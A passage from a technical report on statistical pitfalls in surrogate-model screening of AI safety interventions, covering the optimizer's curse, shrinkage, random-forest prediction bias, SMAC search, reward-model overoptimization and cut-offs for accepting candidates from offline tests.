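In the first section's example, the selected candidate had a score of 0.95 and a true value of 0.82, so its over-prediction was 0.13. The best candidate had a true value of 0.90. If its score was 0.88, its under-prediction was 0.02 and the bound on regret is 0.02 + 0.13 = 0.15. The actual regret was 0.08, which is the bound minus the 0.07 gap between the two scores. If every score is 0.10 too high, the under-prediction is −0.10, the over-prediction is 0.10, and the bound is zero.

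The formula doesn't include the other 298 candidates in a pool of 300, so errors on their scores affect the regret only when they change which candidate comes first. The surrogate could be off by 0.30 on every one of them without changing the regret, as long as none of their scores passed 0.95.

In *Sensitivity-Driven Adaptive Surrogate Modeling for Simulation and Optimization of Dynamical Systems*, Cangelosi and Heinkenschloss (2025) applied a similar idea to planning the flight of a hypersonic vehicle. They used a surrogate for the vehicle's aerodynamics and ran new calculations where an error would most affect the result. This worked better than running them at random points or where the surrogate's possible error was largest.

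### The optimizer's curse

The model tends to over-predict by a large amount for x̂, the candidate with the highest score, even if every score is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

Suppose 100 candidates are equally good, and each score is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The selected candidate is then the one with the largest error. Each error has a 0.977 probability of being below 10 points, so the probability that all 100 are is 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. The selected candidate's score is therefore at least 10 points too high about 90% of the time, and about 12.5 points too high on average.

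The average is the standard deviation σ times a multiplier that depends on the pool size:

| Pool size N | Average over-prediction | Upper bound | Average if σ is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.19σ | 7.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.04σ | 12.5 points |
| 300 | 2.88σ | 3.38σ | 14.4 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.72σ | 16.2 points |

The upper bound comes from Ma and Zhao:

average over-prediction ≤ σ√(2 ln(N + 1))

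The bound holds for normal errors and for others with similarly thin tails, even if the errors are correlated or the candidates differ in quality. It grows slowly, with the square root of log N, and Ma and Zhao show that the over-prediction for equal candidates grows at the same rate. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds less than 4 points here. Advancing several candidates instead of one reduces the average over-prediction but doesn't remove it. If all 300 candidates were equally good, the top twenty would score nearly 10 points too high on average.

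The optimizer's curse does not require normally distributed errors, as *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) shows in a short proof. The selected candidate, x̂, scores at least as high as the truly best candidate, x*, and its true value is no higher, so its over-prediction is at least as large. Because the identity of x* depends only on the true values, the over-prediction at x* averages zero if scores are right on average. The over-prediction at x̂ must therefore average zero or more.

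In Smith and Winkler's examples, over-prediction is worst when the candidates are equally good. With three candidates of equal true value, it averaged 0.85σ. When the true values were one standard deviation apart, the original paper put the average at 0.22σ, but a simulation error had made that figure too low. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives 0.54σ for that gap and 0.21σ for gaps of two standard deviations, so over-prediction shrinks more slowly as the gaps widen than the original paper reported.

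When candidates share errors, the selected candidate's score is less inflated on average. Suppose two equal candidates each get a score that is equally likely to be 5 points too high or 5 points too low. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, and the selected candidate looks 2.5 points too good on average. If the errors always match, both scores are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average over-prediction is zero. For the 100 equal candidates, a correlation of 0.75 between every pair of errors would halve the average over-prediction of 12.5 points. Surrogates often make similar errors on similar candidates, so selecting from 300 near-copies may inflate the top score only as much as selecting from a much smaller pool of distinct candidates.

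*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post with the same title, points out that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but doesn't necessarily make the decision bad. If 100 candidates are equally good, the regret is zero whichever one the team picks. The optimistic estimate does harm if the team reports the score as the candidate's safety, or stops looking for a better candidate because the score seems high enough.

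### When the true values also vary

If the candidates' true values also vary, independently of the errors and with a standard deviation of 5 points, the scores have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.07 points. The highest of 100 scores is then about 2.51 × 7.07 ≈ 17.7 points above the mean.

A candidate reaches the top of the ranking partly by being good and partly by luck. Here true values and errors vary equally, so on average each contributes half of the top score's distance above the mean. The selected candidate's true value is about 8.9 points above the mean, and the surrogate over-predicts it by about the same amount.

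The screen is still well worth doing. The best of the 100 candidates has a true value about 12.5 points above the mean, and the candidate chosen by the screen averages 8.9 points above it, so the average regret is about 3.7 points (calculated before rounding). Picking a candidate at random would have an average regret of 12.5 points.

### When selection causes no over-prediction

All these figures assume that the score is the true value plus an independent error, so candidates with a true value of 0.80 have an average score of 0.80. Selection causes no over-prediction on average under a different condition, where each score equals the average true value of the candidates that receive it. Candidates with a score of 0.80 would then have an average true value of 0.80.

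For example, suppose ten candidates share the top score of 0.90. Five have a true value of 0.85 and five have 0.95, and the surrogate's inputs don't distinguish them. Whichever one the team picks, its expected true value is 0.90, equal to its score. The score is 0.05 too high or too low for that candidate, but picking it for its high score doesn't make either error more likely. In general, this requires the score to be the correct average given everything that affects the selection, including the other candidates' scores if they carry relevant information.

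Surrogates are meant to meet this second condition. With unlimited runs and a suitable form, a regression model would correctly predict the average outcome at given inputs. With 150 noisy tests, some of the noise ends up in the predictions, and the highest predictions tend to be where noise raised the test results. Most real surrogates therefore fall between the two conditions. A team can estimate where its own surrogate falls by grouping held-out tests by predicted score. If tests with scores around 0.90 average 0.84 when measured, the top scores are too high. With so few tests near the top, this is only a rough check.

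### Shrinking the scores

*Shrinkage* turns the first kind of score into the second by pulling each one towards the mean. If true values and errors are independent and both normally distributed, the correct conditional average is

shrunk score = m + (s − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where m is the mean of the true values, τ is their standard deviation and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. With τ and σ both 5 points, the factor is one half, so the top score falls from 17.7 points above the mean to 8.9, which is the average true value of the selected candidate.

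If every score has the same error size, shrinkage removes the average over-prediction but does not change the ranking, so the team picks the same candidate and has the same regret.

When error sizes differ, shrinking the scores toward the mean can change their order. Suppose the mean is 0.70 and τ is 0.08. Candidate A scores 0.92 with a σ of 0.10, perhaps because few past tests resemble it. Candidate B scores 0.88 with a σ of 0.03. A's score shrinks to 0.79 and B's to 0.86, so B is the better choice. Smith and Winkler advise this kind of scepticism and note that it can change the recommendation.

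To shrink scores correctly, a team has to know m, τ and σ. It can estimate σ from the surrogate's errors on held-out tests, after subtracting the noise in the tests themselves. It can then estimate τ² by subtracting σ² from the variance of the scores. In the example, τ² is 50 − 25 = 25, so τ is 5 points. This works only if the errors are independent of the true values. If the surrogate has already smoothed its predictions, the same formula will shrink them a second time.

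*SAGE* (2026), a study of automatic prompt optimisation, estimated from real data that the variants had an average gain of 1.02%, with a standard deviation of 1.88% in the true gains and a typical standard error of 3.05%. The shrinkage factor is therefore only about 0.28. A variant with that standard error and an observed gain of 8% would have an estimated true gain of about 2.9%.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) confirms in simulations of 10,000 experiments that shrunk estimates have no average bias after selection when the assumed mean and spread are right, while unshrunk estimates are too high. If those assumptions are wrong, shrunk estimates can be biased too. If a team assumes τ is 10 points when it is really 5, the factor rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the top score is still 5.3 points too high. If the team assumes τ is 2.5 points, the top score is 5.3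 points too low.

New kinds of intervention are especially difficult, because a mean and spread from 150 past tests may not apply to them. A method that is far better than its predecessors looks the same as one that scored well by luck, and shrinkage moves both scores toward the mean. An earlier version of that study (2025) adds a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment, so the model can shrink some results less than others.

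Another method, due to Efron, does without an assumed distribution of true values. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) describes it for independent, normally distributed errors:

shrunk score = s + σ² × (slope of log f at s)

Here f is the density of all the scores, which a team can estimate from the pool. In the upper tail, candidates become rarer as the score rises, so the slope is negative and the correction lowers the score. In the example, the slope at the top score is −17.7/50 per point, and multiplying it by 25 lowers the score by 8.9 points, as before. The slope is hardest to estimate at the very top because there are few scores there.

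### Three causes that shrinkage does not fix

Noise in the past tests is only one reason for a score to be too high. The other reasons need different remedies.

*Leaving the region covered by past runs.* Pan, Mason and Matar (2021), in *Data-Centric Engineering*, warn that surrogates are prone to error outside their training data and can create false optima. The eight invented tests in the first section had between 1,000 and 10,000 refusal examples. A straight line fitted to them rises by about 0.05 for every thousand examples, and at 15,000 it predicts that 113% of attacks will fail. If the pool includes candidates like that, this surrogate will rank highest the one furthest from anything the team has tested. Repeating the old tests with more seeds wouldn't help, because only tests in the new region can check whether the trend continues.

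Pan and colleagues also note that complex simulators can be discontinuous, and safety interventions may be too. Suppose a team tests steering at strengths of 2, 5 and 8 and measures values of 0.40, 0.85 and 0.70. A parabola through these points predicts a peak value of 0.87 at a strength of 5.75. But if the steered model's responses break down above 5.2 and the value drops to 0.70, the selected setting is 0.17 worse than predicted. This error can occur even when all three measurements are exact and the setting lies well inside the tested range. Only another test between 5 and 8 would reveal the jump. A team can also create jumps by counting a candidate as worthless once it exceeds some limit, such as a maximum loss of capability.

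*An outcome measure that candidates can satisfy without being safer.* The true value v(x) is an average of measured outcomes, and the measure may be wrong. If u(x) is how safe the candidate really is on the same scale, then

s(x) − u(x) = [s(x) − v(x)] + [v(x) − u(x)]

A perfect surrogate removes only the first part. Selection can also enlarge the second part, because a candidate that exploits a flaw in the measure has a higher v(x) than an equally safe one that doesn't. Abdulkadir's measure has this kind of flaw because the same classifier serves as both filter and judge.

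Like noise, the first two causes create a gap between the score and a full evaluation, so the team can find them by evaluating the selected candidate. A flawed measure may leave no gap. A candidate could have a score of 0.95, get 0.95 in the full evaluation and still be no safer than one that gets 0.70. To find out, the team would have to judge the candidate's responses in some other way.

### When the surrogate's peaks are also error peaks

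Even without noise, over-prediction can also be largest at the top because of the surrogate's shape. *LineWalker* (Papageorgiou, Kronqvist and Kumaran, 2023) describes a search method for functions that are slow to evaluate. The method chooses most new runs at or near the surrogate's peaks and valleys, partly because the surrogate's error is sometimes largest there.

Their argument uses the squared error, e(x) = (v(x) − s(x))². For a single input, its slope is

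e′(x) = 2 (v(x) − s(x)) (v′(x) − s′(x))

At a peak of the surrogate, s′(x) is zero. If the true value is also flat there, v′(x) is zero, so the error has zero slope and a peak or a valley at exactly that point. It is a peak if the surrogate is above the true value, and a valley if it is below.

Suppose the true value is 0.90 for every filter strictness between 0.5 and 0.9, but the surrogate's predictions vary between 0.86 and 0.95 over that range. Since these settings are all equally good, the variation in the predictions is entirely error. If the setting with the highest prediction, 0.95, is selected, it is also the one whose value the surrogate overestimates most.

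Papageorgiou and colleagues consider two more cases. If the true value is a series of flat steps, the same argument holds on each step, but the error may also peak at the edges of the steps, and nobody knows in advance where those edges are. If the true value has a gentle slope, the error has a peak close to the surrogate's peak, as long as the surrogate curves sharply enough. Their analysis covers noise-free functions along a single line, and they present it as motivation for their method, not as proof that the method is the best one.

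The flat case may be common among good safety interventions, since the share of failed attacks can't exceed 1 and many good candidates could be bunched just below it. If the true value has a sharp peak, the argument fails, and a smooth surrogate may score the best candidate too low, which adds to the other term in the regret bound.

### What a test on random candidates can miss

A team might check its surrogate by fully evaluating some random candidates and counting how many the surrogate over-predicts by more than a tolerance, say 0.05. Call these candidates *bad*, and let p be their share among all candidates. If the surrogate selects from a pool of N random candidates, Ma and Zhao show that

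chance that the selected candidate is bad ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The right-hand side is the chance that the pool contains any bad candidates. With p = 1% and N = 100, the chance that it contains none is 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366, so the limit is 63%. With N = 300, the limit is 95%.

The selection can reach this limit. Suppose every candidate has a true value of 0.80, and the surrogate scores 99% of them correctly but gives the other 1% a score of 0.95. The surrogate selects one of these overrated candidates whenever the pool contains one, so with random pools of 100, an error that affects 1% of candidates affects about 63% of selections.

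The 63% failure rate is a worst case. If every bad candidate is so unsafe that its score is low even with the over-prediction, the surrogate never selects one. If being bad is unrelated to score, the selected candidate is bad 1% of the time. A p of 1% is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0%, 1% or 63%, and testing random candidates can't distinguish these unless we also check where the errors fall. In Ma and Zhao's experiments, the measured rates never exceeded the limit and were often far below it.

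A team would also need many random tests to rule out the worst case. With p = 1%, a team that fully evaluates 20 random candidates has an 82% chance of finding no bad ones. With N = 100, p would have to be below about 0.05% to guarantee that the selected candidate is bad at most 5% of the time, whatever the pattern of errors. Showing that with 95% confidence would take more than 5,800 random evaluations with no bad results. Testing the candidates that the surrogate selects from fresh pools takes far fewer evaluations, because every one goes to a candidate from the top of a ranking.

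## How random forests err near the best candidates

A random forest predicts by averaging past results, so, unlike a model that follows a trend, it tends to score the best candidates too low and gives many of them nearly the same score.

### Predictions that stay within past results

Because each leaf and the forest as a whole take averages, the forest's score for a candidate x is a weighted average of the past outcomes y₁ to yₙ:

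s(x) = w₁(x) y₁ + w₂(x) y₂ + … + wₙ(x) yₙ

The weights are never negative and add up to one. A past test has a large weight if it often shares a leaf with x. *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different from Unsupervised?* (2025) writes nearest-neighbour models in the same form, with a weight of 1/k for each of the k closest tests.

A random forest's score is an average of past results, so it can't exceed the best of them. Boosted trees and neural networks can predict values outside the range of their training data. *ForeCal* (2024), which uses forests to correct a classifier's probabilities, treats the limit as an advantage because it keeps the corrected values between 0 and 1. The limit is a drawback for a team that hopes to find an intervention safer than any it has tested. If the team's best past result is 0.88, a candidate with a true value of 0.95 can score at most 0.88.

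The straight line in the previous section predicted that 113% of attacks would fail with 15,000 refusal examples. A forest fitted to the same eight tests gives 15,000 examples the same score as 10,000 at the same filter strictness, because every cut lies between two past tests. Unlike 113%, this score is possible, but it doesn't show what the extra 5,000 examples do.

### A tree fitted to eleven tests

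Suppose a team tests steering at eleven strengths, from 0 to 10, and the true value at strength x is 0.90 − 0.03(x − 5)². The tests have no noise. A tree with at least two tests in each leaf makes these predictions:

| Strengths in the leaf | True values | Tree's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0.15, 0.42 | 0.285 |
| 2, 3 | 0.63, 0.78 | 0.705 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 0.87, 0.90, 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 7, 8 | 0.78, 0.63 | 0.705 |
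| 9, 10 | 0.42, 0.15 | 0.285 |

The top leaf covers every strength between 3.5 and 6.5, and the tree predicts 0.88 for all of them. This prediction is 0.02 below the true peak and doesn't show where the peak is. If the team picks a strength at random from this range, the true value averages about 0.88, as predicted, and the average regret is only about 0.02. At the edges of the leaf, however, the true value is 0.83 and the regret is 0.07. Software often breaks ties by taking the first candidate in the list. If the list is sorted by increasing strength, that candidate is the weakest setting in the leaf, which here is one of the worst.

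A forest's predictions form many small steps instead of one wide plateau, because its trees split the data in different places. But those places depend partly on which tests each tree happened to draw, so small differences between the top scores mean little.

Smaller leaves would preserve the peak, but also the noise. Suppose the test at strength 7 came out at 0.92 by luck, when the true value is 0.78. A tree with one test per leaf would then rank strength 7 highest and over-predict it by 0.14. A forest's scores can't exceed the best *measured* result, which may itself be too high.

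### Why extreme values move towards the middle

In *A Numerical Transform of Random Forest Regressors corrects Systematically-Biased Predictions*, Malhotra and Karanicolas (2020) fitted forests to seven standard datasets and found that their predictions were too close to the mean. In a dataset of airfoil noise, the measured levels ranged from 104 to 140 decibels, but the predictions ranged only from 110 to 132.

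To find the cause, they generated 50,000 rows in which the outcome was an exact weighted sum of eight inputs. The bias was still there, so noise could not have caused it. It also remained when they made all the inputs available at every split, or chose the cuts at random. It disappeared only when each leaf held a single row, and then only on the training data. They attribute the bias to each leaf averaging over variation that the cuts above it did not separate.

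This matters most when there are many inputs. Suppose eight on/off components each add 0.05 to a base value of 0.50, and each was on in half of the team's 150 past tests. With about five tests per leaf, the path to a leaf has about five splits, so the leaf averages over the other three components. A candidate with all eight components has a true value of 0.90, but the tree predicts

0.50 + 5 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.025 = 0.825

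A candidate with none of them has a true value of 0.50, but the forest scores it at 0.575. The forest scores good candidates too low and poor ones too high.

When every component is equally likely to be left out of a path, this pull shrinks each gap between candidates to about five-eighths of its true size but keeps their order, so the selection doesn't change. The order becomes less accurate when some components are left out more often than others. A component that appeared in only four of the 150 tests, for example, will rarely get a split of its own, so the forest predicts little benefit from it however much it helps.

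### Corrections and their limits

Malhotra and Karanicolas correct the bias by fitting an S-shaped curve that relates the forest's predictions on its training data to the known outcomes, then applying that curve to new predictions. On the airfoil data, this lowered the mean squared error from 14.2 to 8.4. On power plant data, where the bias was small, the error hardly changed. Like shrinkage that uses the same error size for every score, the correction improves the estimate of the selected candidate's value but doesn't change the ranking, because the curve always rises.

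Hooker and Mentch (2015), in *Bootstrap Bias Corrections for Ensemble Methods*, correct each prediction separately, which can change how the candidates rank. They treat the forest's predictions as if they were the truth, add randomly drawn errors, and fit new trees to the result. Suppose the forest scores a candidate at 0.86 and the new trees score it at 0.83. The new trees' score is 0.03 too low, so the forest's score is probably too low by about as much, and the corrected score is 2 × 0.86 − 0.83 = 0.89.

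On twelve datasets, this correction usually reduced the squared error by 2% to 10%. The reduction was much larger on four of them, up to 74%, and the error rose slightly on two. The gains were largest where the forest already explained most of the variation, which is hard to achieve with 150 noisy safety tests. In the simulations, the corrected predictions had about 50% more variance, which makes the optimizer's curse worse.

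Other corrections have similar trade-offs. Boosted trees showed no such bias in Malhotra and Karanicolas's artificial data, but they overfit small datasets more easily. According to *A Unified Framework for Random Forest Prediction Error Estimation* (2019), a correction based on boosting sometimes left more bias than no correction. *Progression* (2024) uses the forest's weights to fit a straight line on a transformed scale near the edge of the data. This method can predict scores above the best past result, but those predictions are only right if the trend continues.

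### Two interventions that nobody has combined

Forests and linear models also differ on new combinations. In this invented example, a team has tested interventions A and B separately but never together:

| | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured attack success | 40% | 30% | 30% | Not tested |
| Tree's prediction | 40% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Additive linear model's prediction | 40% | 30% | 30% | 20% |

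The tree first separates the tests with A from those without it, then splits the tests without A by B. It can't split the tests with A by B because none of them included B, so the pair lands in the leaf for A alone. Splitting on B first gives the same prediction. The linear model subtracts ten points for each intervention.

The true rate depends on how the interventions interact. If they stop the same attacks, it is 30%. If each independently stops a quarter of the attacks that would have succeeded, it is 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 22.5%. The linear model's prediction of 20% is correct only if they stop entirely different attacks. The rate could also be 38% if the interventions interfere with each other, as two conflicting instructions in a system prompt might.

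The linear model selects the pair. If the true rate is 38%, it has promised 18 percentage points more safety than the pair provides, and either intervention alone would have been 8 points better. The fully grown tree has a three-way tie between A, B and the pair. With ties broken at random, it avoids the pair two times out of three, and its promise is off by 8 points when it doesn't. (In a forest of very shallow trees, the pair would come first, because a tree that cuts only on B groups A alone with the untreated tests.)

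If the true rate is 20%, the linear model is right, and the tree misses a gain of 10 points two times out of three. If 38% and 20% are equally likely, the average regret is 4.0 points for the linear model and 4.7 for the tree, so the tree's more cautious prediction doesn't lead to a better choice. It does change the result the team expects. Testing A and B together would show which rate is correct, which more tests of each alone would not do.

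### When the trees agree for lack of data

A forest's uncertainty is usually measured by how much its trees' predictions differ. In the example of A and B, every tree that splits on either one predicts about 30% for the pair, so the estimated uncertainty is close to zero for the one combination that nobody has tested. Each tree is trained on a different sample of the past tests, and a combination missing from every sample doesn't make their predictions differ.

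A similar problem occurs outside the tested range. *BARK* (2025) describes a search with Bayesian trees, a different model that also divides the inputs into regions. When the cuts could fall only at past data points, the estimated uncertainty was constant beyond the data, and the search failed to explore there. Drawing cuts evenly across the whole allowed range fixed this. Ordinary forests also place their cuts within the data, so they should have the same problem.

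*mlr3mbo* (Becker, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a software package for model-based search, lists several ways to estimate a forest's uncertainty and describes them as more or less heuristic. One adds the variance inside the leaves to the variance between trees. If three trees predict 0.84, 0.79 and 0.86, the standard deviation between them is about 0.03. If results within a leaf typically have a standard deviation of 0.05, the combined standard deviation is √(0.03² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.06. This estimate includes more of the noise, but it still wouldn't flag the untested pair as uncertain, because the results in the leaf for A alone are similar.

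Becker and colleagues expect Gaussian processes to give better-calibrated uncertainty than forests when data are scarce, and *Frugal Bayesian Optimization* (2026) also calls the forest's estimates coarser. Becker and colleagues still consider forests a good option if some inputs are categories or exist only for certain values of other inputs, as is common with safety interventions.

### How SMAC searches with a forest

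The best-known search method built on random forests is SMAC. *Sequential Model-Based Optimization for General Algorithm Configuration*, by Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, introduced it as a way to tune software such as CPLEX, a commercial optimisation program with 76 relevant settings. SMAC is a form of sequential sampling that fits a new forest after each round of runs.

SMAC ranks configurations by *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero. Suppose the best result so far is 0.88 and prediction errors are normally distributed. A candidate with a predicted score of 0.86 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has an expected improvement of 0.012, while one with a predicted score of 0.875 and a standard deviation of 0.01 has an expected improvement of 0.002. SMAC therefore ranks the lower-scoring candidate first.

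A forest's score can't exceed the best past result, so without an uncertainty estimate the forest would never predict an improvement. For the pair of A and B, the score equals the best past result and the estimated uncertainty is almost zero, so the expected improvement is almost zero too.

SMAC therefore alternates the forest's choices with random configurations, which give later forests unbiased training data. *Auto-WEKA* (2012), which uses SMAC to choose machine-learning methods, describes the random configurations as protection in case the model's predictions are wrong.

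The forest still helped SMAC find better settings. On one set of CPLEX problems, the average solving time fell from 4.87 seconds with the default settings to 1.20 seconds with SMAC's. The same procedure choosing settings only at random reached 2.81 seconds. For a program with four settings, random choices did nearly as well as SMAC. *SMAC3* (2021) reports that SMAC has since tuned programs with more than 300 settings. Each improvement SMAC finds also raises the limit on the next forest's predictions. A team that screens its candidates only once doesn't get this benefit.

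A standard forest is also designed to be equally accurate everywhere. According to *A Survey of Methods for Automated Algorithm Configuration* (2022), GGA++, another tuning method, differs in this respect. Hagg (2017) argues in *Hierarchical Surrogate Modeling for Illumination Algorithms* that a surrogate for optimisation only has to be accurate near the best solutions. More data there would help a forest. In the steering example, extra tests at strengths 4.5 and 5.5 would let the tree split its top leaf. Data from earlier searches can help for the same reason. In *Efficient Benchmarking of Algorithm Configuration Procedures via Model-Based Surrogates*, Eggensperger, Lindauer and colleagues (2017) fitted forests to the runs of tuning programs and found that the forests reproduced both the high- and the low-performing regions.

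### Failure rates by type of model

Ma and Zhao measured how often different surrogates over-predicted their selected candidate by more than the tolerance. For the task of choosing gradient-boosting settings, they fitted each type of surrogate ten times for each kind of training data, with 120 candidates per fit. Forests and nearest-neighbour models over-predicted up to a third of random candidates. But as the pool grew to 1,000, the share of selected candidates they over-predicted fell to 0.1% or less on average.

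The pull towards the middle can explain this. It raises the scores of poor candidates, like the one with a true value of 0.50 and a score of 0.575, and lowers the scores of good ones. Most over-predictions are therefore near the bottom of the ranking, and the selected candidate is less likely to come from there when the pool is larger.

Ridge regression has no upper limit on its scores, and its results varied far more. With representative training data, each of the ten ridge fits over-predicted 28% to 33% of random candidates. In pools of 1,000, four over-predicted more than 97% of their selections, and five over-predicted less than 1%. On the support vector machine task, two ridge fits made in the same way over-predicted 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates, but one failed in none of its selections from pools of 1,000 and the other failed in all of them. On the architecture task, ridge regression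 failed in 95% of selections from pools of 100, even with representative data.

For ridge regression, a top predicted score far above the best past result is a useful warning sign, and checking for it needs no new evaluations. Across 60 ridge fits on the boosting task, the size of this excess separated the fits that usually failed from the others almost perfectly (0.996, where 0.5 is chance). It did not work for 60 boosted-tree fits, although only seven of those failed. The check is useless for a forest, because a forest's top predicted score never exceeds the best past result.

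A forest that rarely over-predicts the candidate it selects can still miss the best ones. On the boosting task, the candidate a forest selected from a pool of 100 was in the top 1% of all candidates 33% of the time, compared with an expected 1% for a random pick. About 63% of such pools contain at least one top-1% candidate, so the forest failed to select one in roughly half of the pools where it could have.

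A forest is therefore more likely to score an excellent candidate too low than to score a lesser one as excellent. This is only a tendency, and the low failure rates come from a single machine-learning task. Lucky test results, a sudden drop in value inside a leaf, or an untested combination can each make a forest's top score too high. The two ridge fits also show that a surrogate's type and training recipe don't determine how it will behave, so the team has to test the particular forest it plans to use.

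### Neural surrogates under strong optimisation

Unlike random forests, neural networks can predict values above any in their training data. Their predictions are also smooth, so an optimiser can follow the slope to the highest-scoring input. A forest's predictions are constant within each region, so they give the optimiser no slope there.

Researchers have studied this most closely with reward models, networks that predict how much people will like a response. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgement and optimised language models against smaller reward models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

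Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to forecast the early part of such a curve before any optimisation. They start with a set of items that several people have rated, and gradually give more weight to those with a high proxy score, such as the score from a reward model. If d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new weights and the original ones, the gain in human-rated quality is approximately

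gain ≈ A√d + Bd

A measures how closely human ratings follow the proxy score, and a negative B means the gain levels off. Gao and colleagues had fitted the same form to results from picking the best of several responses. With invented values of A = 0.5 and B = −0.6, the gain is 0.044 at d = 0.01 and 0.098 at d = 0.10. Without the B term, the gain at d = 0.10 would be 0.158.

Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items and tested the forecast on the rest, using ratings of summaries, translations and stories. The forecast had a smaller error than one based on A alone. When they trained a language model against a proxy, the gain measured by another reward model was only about half of what the reweighting would have produced at the same d.

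The main tests only go up to d = 0.10, and Choi and colleagues make no forecast for strong optimisation. Screening involves much stronger optimisation than those tests. The standard formula for picking the best of N independent candidates is d = ln N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 0.19 for a pool of two and 4.7 for a pool of 300.

Another response is to train the surrogate to be pessimistic, as *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) proposes. During training, the method searches for inputs that the network scores highly, then lowers those scores relative to the network's scores on real data. This makes false peaks harder for an optimiser to find, but it can also lower the score of a new candidate that really is better.

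Ma and Zhao tested a simpler kind of pessimism, with boosted trees that predict the 20th percentile of the outcome instead of the average. On the boosting task, two such fits over-predicted 7.5% and 13% of random candidates by more than the tolerance. They made errors this large on a smaller share of their selections at every pool size, and on none in pools of 1,000. On the support vector machine task, two fits with the same settings over-predicted 9% and 11.6% of random candidates. The first caused no problems, but the second over-predicted 30% of its selections from pools of 100.

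## Deciding which candidates to advance and which to drop

Once the surrogate has scored all 300 candidates, the team can accept each one on its score alone, drop it, or send it to a full evaluation. The team has only twenty full evaluations available, so it will have to drop most of the candidates.

Wrongly dropping a candidate is much harder to notice than wrongly advancing one. If the team advances a poor candidate because the surrogate scored it highly, the full evaluation reveals the error and adds a useful row to the data. But the team never runs that evaluation on an excellent candidate it dropped because of a low score, so the error stays hidden. Furtado and Andreão know that their forest missed 21 of 165 optimal runs only because they had already simulated all of them.

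A team that wrongly drops a candidate may also repeat the mistake in later rounds. Suppose the team has tested steering twice and got bad results both times by chance. The surrogate gives every steering candidate a low score, the team drops them all, and the next surrogate is trained on the same two steering tests. Testing more filters will not correct this. *ReSI* reduces the risk by giving some candidates with poor early results a second trial.

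### Predicting effects across interventions

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) studies the same three-way choice for companies that change products built on language models. In its main example, an offline test measures how often a customer-support agent's replies resolve a ticket correctly. An A/B test, which gives the new version to a random share of users, measures how many customers need no human help and don't come back within seven days. The company wants to know which changes it can release or reject after the offline test alone.

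The paper uses "surrogate" as clinical researchers do, for a measure that stands in for the outcome of interest. Its surrogate is the offline test, and it does not cover statistical models that score candidates before anyone has tested them. The paper's algebra also works if such a model's score replaces the offline test and a full evaluation replaces the A/B test, but this is an analogy, and nobody appears to have tried it on safety interventions.

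Each past intervention gives one data point, consisting of its effect on the surrogate measure and its effect on the target measure, both relative to the unchanged system. These data points can be used to test whether the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the target across a class of comparable interventions. A judge's agreement with human graders on 95% of responses doesn't establish this, and neither does a benchmark's ranking ten different models as users do, because those results compare responses and models rather than interventions.

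A surrogate score can be perfectly linked to the outcome within every experiment and still fail to predict whether the next intervention will help. In one of Schultzberg's constructions, each intervention raises the surrogate score by 1 or 2 points and changes the outcome by +1 or −1, and the two effects are unrelated. Within each experiment, the intervention affects the outcome only through the score, but a higher score improves the outcome for half of the interventions and worsens it for the other half. Refusals could behave like this if one intervention makes a model refuse more harmful requests and another makes it refuse more people who need urgent medical advice.

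The reverse happens in a second construction, where every intervention's average effect on the score equals its average effect on the outcome, although individual users' scores do not explain their outcomes. The score then predicts every intervention's average effect perfectly, but it would fail a standard test of whether it accounts for the outcome within an experiment.

### Correcting for noise in both measurements

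In the support example, the true effects on the two measures have a squared correlation of 0.6. The true offline effects have a variance of 4 and the measurement noise adds 1. The true online effects have a variance of 0.09 and the noise adds another 0.09. The squared correlation between the measured effects is therefore

4/(4 + 1) × 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) × 0.6 = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

The squared correlation can be corrected for noise by subtracting the known noise variance from each measured variance. The covariance needs no correction if the two sets of errors are unrelated. Here the squared covariance is 0.216, so the squared correlation is 0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24 before correction and 0.216 / (4 × 0.09) = 0.6 after. A team that saw only the uncorrected value might discard a useful measure.

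The corrected figure is right on average but imprecise. Schultzberg simulated histories of 200 interventions with a true squared correlation of 0.5 and noise as large as the real variation. The uncorrected estimates averaged 0.13, while the corrected estimates averaged 0.53 with a typical error of 0.17.

The correction fails if the two measurements share errors, as they would if a pilot and the full evaluation used the same prompts. When the errors had a correlation of 0.3, the estimate in the support example rose from about 0.6 to 0.86. Using separate prompts for the two measurements makes shared errors less likely.

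Subtracting the shared error afterwards works poorly when a team is choosing between several cheap measures. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, simulated this choice using data from 262 past experiments. The simulation ordered 81.7% of pairs of measures correctly without any correction and 64.3% with the most aggressive correction. The better measures tended to have more shared error, so subtracting it narrowed the gaps between measures without reducing the noise.

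### Cut-offs for accepting and dropping

If the true effects and the errors are normally distributed, the history gives a prediction for each new intervention. In the support example, past effects averaged 0.5 points offline and 0.05 points online. For a measured offline effect of x points,

predicted online effect = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

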